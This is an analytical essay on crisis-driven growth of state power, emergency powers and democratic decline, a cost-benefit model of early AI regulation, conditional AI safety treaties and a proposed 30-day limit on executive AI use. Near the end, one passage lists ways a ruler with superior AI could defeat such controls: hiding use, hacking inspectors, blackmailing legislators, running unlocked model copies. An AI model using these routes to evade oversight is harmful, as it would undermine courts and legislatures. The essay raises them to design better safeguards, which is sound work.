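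In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that the US government grew in spurts during wars and depressions and then shrank only part of the way back, a pattern he called a ratchet. In his account, each crisis left behind institutions such as agencies and laws, and changed what people thought it normal for a government to do. Higgs did not think that emergencies were enough on their own to make government grow. During the depression of the 1890s, he argued, the ideas of the time still held it back.

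Higgs told the history of one country, so he could not show what would have happened without the crises. Young and Bologna (2016), in *Crises and Government*, looked for a ratchet in 70 countries between 1966 and 2010. They took crisis dates from other economists and measured how the size and scope of government had changed five and ten years later. They generally found no statistically significant effect, though inflation and currency crises seem to have led to less regulation.

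History News Network's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect* answers such critics that a government's power is not the same as its spending and can't be tracked in a neat series of numbers. That is true of the Patriot Act, which would hardly show up in a budget. The answer is weaker against Young and Bologna, who did try to measure scope. A better reply might be that they studied financial crises, when governments are often short of money, and that the ratchet matters most after wars and attacks.

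### Emergencies and democratic decline

Political scientists have tested a narrower claim, that emergencies damage democracy. A state of emergency is a formal declaration that gives the executive powers it does not normally have, and about nine in ten national constitutions provide for one. *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019) compared years with and without a state of emergency in 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016, and found that democracies were 59 per cent more likely to decline in years with one. A later version of the paper, *Autocratization by Decree*, puts the figure at 75 per cent.

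Both figures are relative. If, for illustration, 2 in 100 democracies would start to decline in an ordinary year, a 59 per cent increase would raise that to a little over 3 in 100. Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019) bases its 54 cases of decline on the judgements of country experts and allows for factors such as wealth and inequality. Democracy collapsed in 86 per cent of the declines that coincided with a state of emergency. The article gives no figure for declines without one, so it is hard to know how much the emergency contributed.

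Their main example is Turkey. After a failed coup in 2016, President Erdoğan declared an emergency that let him issue decrees with the force of law. His government jailed more than 40,000 people, dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs and closed 1,500 civil groups.

Turkey also shows why the cause is hard to establish. Erdoğan had been gathering power for years before the coup attempt, and he might have continued without an emergency. An emergency can be a symptom of decline as well as make it worse, as the fever in the title of the 2019 study suggests. Lührmann and Rooney say that emergencies "coincide with" decline, and their comparison can't show more than that.

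*Political Consequences of Natural Disasters* (Rydén, Povitkina and colleagues, 2024) separates emergencies by their cause, using data on 170 countries from 1960 to 2019. It compares each country with its own average and with other countries in the same year. Democracy scores fell when governments declared an emergency because of armed conflict or mass protest, did not change after terrorist attacks, and rose after natural disasters.

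The rise after natural disasters seems implausibly large. At 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, it is about seventeen times the rise Rydén and colleagues found for a year with any natural disaster, whether or not an emergency was declared, and they describe the improvements after disasters as short-lived. The difference between kinds of emergency is more believable, because Peltz's *The abuse of emergency provisions* found a similar one in established democracies between 1973 and 2018. Emergencies declared over human-made domestic events were associated with democratic decline, and those declared over natural disasters were not. However, *Climate disasters are putting democracies to the test*, from the University of California research institute IGCC, reports that repeated natural disasters make democratic decline 1.5 times more likely, and attributes this mainly to emergency measures.

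Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, examined 853 emergency declarations and judged 115 of them, about one in seven, unlawful. Governments broke the rules more often after political turmoil than after natural disasters. Voigt and Bjørnskov also tested whether emergency powers save lives, as their supporters promise. They studied natural disasters because governments cannot cause them in order to gain power. They scored each constitution on how easily a leader can declare an emergency and which powers the leader gains, such as dissolving parliament, suspending rights or censoring the press. Their data covered up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011.

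More people died in disasters where the constitution gave the leader more powers, even after the two economists allowed for the number of people affected, national income and the type of government. The power to suspend rights had the strongest link with deaths. In the worst disasters, countries that gave their leaders more powers also committed more abuses such as torture and political killing.

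But the pattern was the same whether or not the government had declared an emergency. If the extra powers caused the damage, their effect should be largest while a leader is using them. It seems at least as likely that generous emergency powers are more common in states that treat their people badly anyway. Bjørnskov and Voigt read their result as causal. They checked that disaster-prone countries had not written looser constitutions, but that check rules out only one of the alternative explanations.

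Counting emergency declarations also misses a good deal. India's government revoked the special status of Jammu and Kashmir in 2018–2019 through a mix of emergency measures and constitutional change, according to the Israel Democracy Institute. In the same period the president issued numerous orders on the government's initiative, which the institute regards as undeclared rule by decree. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, an essay in the University of Chicago Law Review, warns that the supposed link between terrorism and democratic decline rests on little theory or evidence. It tentatively concludes that terrorism does most harm by speeding up the growth of the security apparatus and by poisoning politics, neither of which requires a declaration.

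### Who the rules would bind

These studies make it likely that a crisis with a human enemy strengthens the executive, probably more than a flood or an earthquake does. The political effect of an AI disaster would therefore depend largely on its cause. If a faulty system shut down hospitals, the response might resemble that to an industrial accident, with an inquiry and new duties for companies. If terrorists or a foreign state used AI to do it, a government could ask for powers to monitor what people do with AI, license models and take over data centres, and a frightened legislature might grant them within weeks. Those rules would bind the public and companies but leave the government with fewer limits than before.

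Exposed government abuse can lead to limits on the government, as it did with the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 and South Korea's 2025 law on troops in parliament. Both laws came after the rulers responsible had lost office, and both needed a legislature that could still act. People who count on a disaster to produce limits on principals are therefore counting on an abuse that is exposed and fails.

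### A small model

Both sides could accept that early rules are unlikely and still disagree about whether to work for them. Some arithmetic with invented numbers shows where the disagreement lies. Early effort is worth its cost if

*D* × *e* × *h* × [(1 − *q*)*L* + *qS*] > *C*

Here *h* is the chance of a severe AI event, say 0.1, and *q* is the chance that people could recover from it and still change the rules. A recoverable event causes a loss *S* of 50, and an unrecoverable one a loss *L* of 1,000. The expression in square brackets is the average loss from a severe event. Early rules would remove a share *e* of the risk, say 0.3. A campaign for early rules raises the chance that they are adopted by *D*, say 0.05, at a cost *C* of 0.5, in the same units as the losses.

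With *q* at 0.9, the average loss is 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 50, or 145. Multiplying by 0.05, 0.3 and 0.1 gives an expected gain of 0.22, which is less than the cost of 0.5, so waiting is better. With *q* at 0.5, the average loss is 525 and the expected gain is 0.79, so early effort is better. The two options are equally good when *q* is about 0.7.

In this example, acting early is justified even if early rules remain unlikely, as long as it raises their odds by five percentage points and at least three in ten severe events would be beyond recovery. People who think the first AI disaster will resemble Chernobyl should therefore mostly wait and prepare, while people who think it may resemble a successful coup should act early.

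The result is sensitive to the other numbers too.

| Assumption | Gain if *q* = 0.9 | Gain if *q* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.22 | 0.79 |
| The campaign raises the chance of rules by 2.5 points, not 5 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| The rules remove only 10% of the unrecoverable risk | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| An unrecoverable event costs 3,000, not 1,000 | 0.52 | 2.29 |

The third row matters most for obedient AI. Rules that make companies publish safety plans might prevent a fair number of accidents but do almost nothing about the worst risk, a government misusing AI, especially if they exempt its security services. A campaign to limit the government's own use of AI would address that risk directly but would probably have a smaller chance of success.

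The fourth row shows how easily the size of *L* can decide the result. Someone who counts the loss of all future generations could set *L* in the billions, and then almost any campaign would be worthwhile, however small its chance of success. This is a reason to distrust conclusions that depend on *L* alone.

### What the model leaves out

The model's most serious omission is the harm done by the rules themselves. A bad rule does harm every year, whether or not a severe event comes, so the model should subtract *D* times that annual harm without multiplying it by the one-in-ten chance of an event. At *q* = 0.5, early effort is no longer worthwhile once the rules would deprive society of more than about 6 units of benefits. This is the arithmetic behind Collingridge's worry, and a defender of early action has to show that the proposed rules would do less harm than that. A ban on using AI to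 rig elections would easily meet this test, but a cap on all large training runs might not, because it would also delay useful medicines and tools.

The calculation also omits a benefit of acting early, which is that a draft that fails this year may be the one leaders use after a disaster. At *q* = 0.9, early effort would be worthwhile if having a good draft ready after a recoverable event were worth a little over 3 units, which is small compared with the 50 units lost in the event. Agreeing in advance on rules that take effect only after a trigger goes a step further than having a draft ready.

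The model also treats the choice as one that people make once. In practice they can wait a year, learn more and decide again, which strengthens the case for waiting unless the delay makes rules harder to adopt. Delay may make limits on principals harder to adopt, because a government that has come to rely on AI for policing has more to lose from them, and a party that expects to keep control of that government has less reason to accept them.

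The model also leaves out rival countries. If one country restrained its developers and another did not, the early rules might move the risk abroad instead of reducing it, and *e* would be lower than the drafters hoped. This problem affects limits on building AI much more than limits on how a government treats its own citizens.

Finally, *S* covers the damage from a recoverable event but not what a government does with the powers it gains afterwards. If one in ten recoverable events ended with a ruler nobody could remove, then at *q* = 0.9 the chance of a full recovery would drop to 0.81, and the expected gain from early effort would rise from 0.22 to 0.35. That is still below the cost. An early rule would also prevent this further loss only if it bound the government as well as the companies.

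## Agreeing now on rules that take effect after a trigger

Governments that can't agree to restrict AI now may still be able to agree on what to do if it becomes more dangerous. They would agree on a rule before a disaster, but the duty to follow it would begin later. They could prepare a full draft, which would have no legal force until governments adopted it. They could ratify a framework convention, which binds members to principles and adds duties through later protocols. Or they could sign a conditional treaty, which binds them now to act when a trigger is met.

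### Drafts kept ready

Chatham House recommends "off-the-shelf" treaties, which officials draft in advance and leaders can adopt quickly once a crisis makes them willing. It sets three conditions. States must already have agreed on the core of the text, including the main obligations, the wording and, in general terms, how to deal with violations. The text must have separable parts and be easy to amend, so that governments can adapt it to the crisis they face. The bodies that implement it must be ready to use existing enforcement mechanisms.

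Chatham House's example is the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol. In 2009 the United States, Canada and Mexico proposed cuts to HFCs, the climate-warming substitutes for CFCs. Some large developing countries objected for years. Negotiators kept working on the text, partly in informal talks where nobody had to defend an official position, and the parties adopted the amendment in October 2016.

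The Kigali Amendment is good evidence that a prepared text saves time when the politics change. But the politics changed partly because the American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2013 to work together on HFCs, not because of a disaster. The drafters were also amending a treaty that already had members, a fund and expert panels, and an AI draft would have none of these.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) offers a nearly complete draft for AI. States would regulate systems trained with more than 10²¹ calculations and ban those trained with more than 10²⁴. They would also have to prepare and regularly test plans for stopping a dangerous training run or cutting off access to a model. Thresholds like these go out of date quickly. The EU's threshold is ten times Miotti's limit, and California's is a hundred times. Governments that adopted his figures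 unchanged in 2026 would have to ban models that millions of people use. The draft provides for yearly reviews of the threshold, but only after the treaty is in force.

A draft requires no concessions before the disaster, so it is easy to produce but commits nobody. After the disaster, its supporters would still have to persuade each government to sign and ratify it. Chatham House accepts that this depends on political will at the time. It also suggests leaving enforcement, cost-sharing and limits on sovereignty until governments bring the text into force. These may be the hardest parts to agree on, as the failure of the detailed Baruch Plan in 1946 suggests.

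### Principles first, duties later

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the treaty proposals made since 2023. In one of them, Villalobos and Maas propose a framework convention. States first ratify a broad text that sets goals and creates institutions, and later negotiate protocols with specific duties. The 1992 UN climate convention works this way, and so did the Vienna Convention that preceded the Montreal Protocol.

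A framework convention followed by protocols lets governments start while they are still unsure about the technology, but they have to agree to each protocol separately. The United States ratified the climate convention but never ratified the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which would have obliged it to cut emissions. To make stalling less likely, Villalobos and Maas would list the intended protocols in the convention, with a timetable for each.

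The talks on autonomous weapons, held under the same framework convention as the ban on blinding lasers, show the limits of a timetable. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on a binding agreement, according to the Los Angeles Times. But the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so one state can block a proposal that nearly a hundred support (The News International, *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'*, 2026). During the talks, Russia's procedural objections forced the cancellation of several meetings, and the final text leaves open whether any rules agreed by 2028 would be binding.

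Majority voting, which the ozone treaty allows for tightening existing limits, would keep a minority of states from blocking protocols. But the states that block protocols under a consensus rule would probably refuse to join a convention in which others could outvote them.

### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

In November 2024 TIME published a proposal by the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, for a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. The signatories, including at least the United States and China, would promise to halt potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping human control. Public AI safety institutes, which test models for governments, would decide when AI had reached that point. A developer could continue if it showed that the risk of losing control of its model was below, for example, 0.002 per cent a year.

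The proposal borrows that figure from nuclear reactors, but it is less strict than it looks if many systems run at once. If 50 systems each carried that level of risk independently, the combined risk would be about 0.1 per cent a year, or 1 per cent over a decade. The risk allowed for each system is also far too small for anyone to measure. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's institute as saying that its tests cannot certify a system as safe.

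The fuller version that Scholefield and colleagues recommend has two stages. The treaty would set a computing threshold above which developers come under supervision. Other proposals set thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations, but under this one the institutes would choose and revise the number. The institutes would test models above the threshold during development, with access to the models' inner workings, and accredited private firms would audit the developers' security and management. Cloud companies would report how much computing their customers use. The treaty would cover both military and civilian models.

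In the second stage, if the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the state would have to make sure its developer paused. According to the paper's summary, the institutes would have authority to pause development, but under the detailed terms they would make the finding and governments would enforce the pause.

An institute may be able to test thoroughly only the models developed in its own country. In that case, American officials would judge American models, Chinese officials would judge Chinese ones, and each side would have to accept the other's results. When the paper appeared, China had no official institute, although researchers had identified five Chinese bodies that together did similar work. If the danger came from a government's own use of obedient AI, the officials who had to declare the risk unacceptable would work for that government.

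| Form | What governments must do before the disaster | What remains to be won afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Draft kept ready | Agree on a text, without signing it | Signature, ratification and the postponed disputes |
| Framework convention | Ratify principles and a procedure | Each protocol with real duties |
| Conditional treaty | Ratify the duty to halt; set up testing and inspection | A finding that the trigger is met, and obedience to it |

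### Why a distant condition is easier to accept

Governments disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive, or whether it will. The post *US China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* argues that a conditional treaty solves this problem, since it limits development only when a serious threat gets close. A government that thinks the danger is decades away expects no limits for a long time, while one that thinks it is near gets the protection it wants. TIME's article mentions the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who compared worrying about existential risk from AI to worrying about turbojet safety in 1920. Somebody who believes that should not mind promising to accept limits if a serious threat gets close, though he might object to the audits, which start at once, and to the risk of a false alarm.

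A distant trigger also preserves what Brennan and Buchanan call the veil of uncertainty, because no government knows whether it will be ahead in AI when the trigger is met.

But a government that had good reason to sign such a treaty may later have good reason to break it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government would lose 100 units from a halt and puts the chance of a halt at 10 per cent. If the treaty's other benefits, such as knowing more about its rival's laboratories, are worth 15 units, it signs, because its expected loss is only 10. If the trigger is later met, it faces the full loss of 100, has already had most of the benefits, and knows whether it is ahead of its rival. It will comply only if it has come to believe in the danger or if breaking the treaty would be worse for it than halting.

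### Disputes, delays and exits

Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, any participant could notify the UN Security Council that Iran was seriously violating the deal. The old UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could help bring the sanctions back but could not block them. In 2020, two years after leaving the deal, the United States tried to use this procedure, and most of the Council replied that it was no longer a participant. Britain, France and Germany used it in August 2025. The UN restored the sanctions in September, but Russia and China rejected the move as invalid, although Iran had plainly exceeded the deal's limits on enriching uranium. The design still left room to argue about who was entitled to use the procedure.

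An AI trigger such as "too close to loss of control" would be easier to dispute than a limit on uranium because it is much vaguer. A government could also delay a finding that the trigger had been met by asking for another round of tests, or withdraw from the agreement, as North Korea did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, calls for a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which would not require the two countries to trust each other. The brakes would have to be in place before a warning sign appeared. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* describes one kind, in which governments stop the production of chips that can train new models and allow only chips that run approved ones. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines needed to produce AI chips,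 so a few controls would have a large effect. But the existing training chips would have to be phased out, which could take years. If governments began only when the trigger was met, developers could keep training on the chips they already had.

### What happened to Anthropic's pause

AI companies have tried setting triggers for themselves through if-then commitments. Under a definition quoted in a comment on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the developer commits to delaying a model if the safeguards are not ready. Anthropic adopted such a policy in September 2023. The original version "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if capabilities advance faster than safeguards, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams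 and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

On 24 February 2026 the company replaced the policy with a version that omits the pledge to pause. Anthropic (2026) explained that the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial it supported was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Governments had also done little and had become more interested in competitiveness. No company could provide some of the safeguards that later levels seemed to need on its own. RAND considers security against the most capable states' top-priority operations "currently not possible".

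Williams and Freund also report the company's argument that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a threshold had been reached, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. On 10 February, two weeks before the policy changed, Anthropic (2026) announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work. But it admitted that it was becoming hard to rule out that the model had reached the threshold, and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. The new policy drops that threshold and keeps only a much higher one, at which AI would compress two years of progress into one.

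Since the policy's second version, a footnote to the pledge had already allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones was about to pass a threshold. Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they would rather it be honest about this than make a promise it would not keep. They also think a pause would have credibly signaled danger and might have led others to act. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but it would have that freedom even without a policy.

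The if-then method did work in May 2025, when the company switched on stronger protections against chemical and biological misuse at what it calls reasonable cost. But the company backed away from the commitment when keeping it might have meant falling behind competitors. A treaty binding those competitors would remove that reason for backing away, though the thresholds would be just as ambiguous.

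One answer is to design better tests. Luca Righetti, as summarised by Scholefield and colleagues, recommends tests whose results could plainly justify a halt, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon. Anthropic's experience suggests that such trials may be too slow. Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead require developers to provide evidence that a system is safe. Development would then halt if safety were in doubt, which makes the rule safer but much harder for governments to accept.

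A law can also make a company keep its own promises. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to follow the safety plans they publish, but they may rewrite a plan if they publish and justify the change. A trigger in such a plan therefore binds a company only until the company changes it.

### A 30-day limit on emergency use

Limits on principals can also use triggers. A law could forbid a president to use advanced AI for purposes such as monitoring the whole population, commanding armed drones inside the country or replacing officials who refuse an order. In an emergency, the president would be allowed to do these things for 30 days, after which the permission would lapse unless the legislature voted to renew it.

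The main advantage of the 30-day rule is that an emergency ends unless a majority in Congress votes to continue it. Under current US law, Congress can end a national emergency only with a resolution that the president may veto, as Trump did in 2019 when it tried to end his emergency at the Mexican border. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote. The rule also works without an order from anyone, unlike the Kill Switch bill, which relies on the president's own homeland security secretary to issue one.

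South Africa's constitution has a similar rule. A state of emergency ends after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, and any extension after the first needs the votes of 60 per cent of the members. The higher majority matters because frightened or obedient legislatures tend to renew emergency powers. Turkey's parliament extended the 2016 state of emergency seven times. France's parliament extended the one declared after the November 2015 Paris attacks six times, then moved some of the powers into ordinary law.

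Anybody can check whether the lapse in the 30-day rule has occurred, because it depends only on the date and the absence of a vote. It is harder to establish when the 30 days begin. If the clock ran from the declaration of an emergency, a president could avoid it by not declaring one, so it should run from the first forbidden use. A president could still call that use something else, as the Obama administration did with its air campaign in Libya, so the law would have to list the forbidden uses in detail.

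The president cannot be the one who certifies that a listed use has begun. The rules could require a cloud company to tell the legislature and a court within a day of a government customer starting such a use, and a judge could then set the official start date. But cloud companies can see how much computing a customer uses more easily than what it is for, and armies have their own data centres. Inspectors who answer to the legislature would need access to those centres, and officials who reported a hidden use would need legal protection.

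For AI crises, Chatham House recommends emergency powers that start automatically when preset conditions are met, subject to court oversight and transparency. A ruler who wants those powers has a reason to fake the conditions, whereas a trigger that starts a deadline gives him a reason to hide what he is doing. A country could put the automatic powers under the 30-day limit, but it would then have to guard against both faked conditions and concealment.

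A principal with better AI than everybody else could defeat the rule in several ways. He could conceal the first use, or break into the judge's and inspectors' systems and falsify the records. He could spy on legislators and blackmail enough of them to win the vote, or produce convincing evidence of a new threat on day 29. He might also achieve his aim in less than 30 days, before the permission lapsed. If he needed longer, he could declare another emergency, unless the law barred a second one on the same grounds. He could also carry on without permission, and if AI had replaced the soldiers and officials who might have refused, nobody would be left to enforce the rule.

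Technical locks could help with some of this. The government's systems could be built to stop working without a new digital key every 30 days, or every three days at first. Each key could require the agreement of three out of five key-holders chosen by different institutions. If a ruler had a 20 per cent chance of corrupting each holder independently, his chance of corrupting at least three would be about 6 per cent. But if all five relied on the same software and his AI found a flaw in it, he could get all the keys at once. He might also remove the lock, or run a copy of the model on computers that never had one, so the lock is useful only if somebody outside the executive can find unauthorised copies. The legislature and courts would probably need capable AI of their own to do that.

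A sitting president has little reason to sign such a law, but the law could also wait for a trigger before taking effect. Like the Twenty-second Amendment, the 30-day rule could exempt the sitting president. It could begin with the next presidential term, which neither party can be sure of winning, and nobody could dispute whether that date had arrived. Until then, the incumbent could use AI without the limit, including to stay in office after the current term ends.
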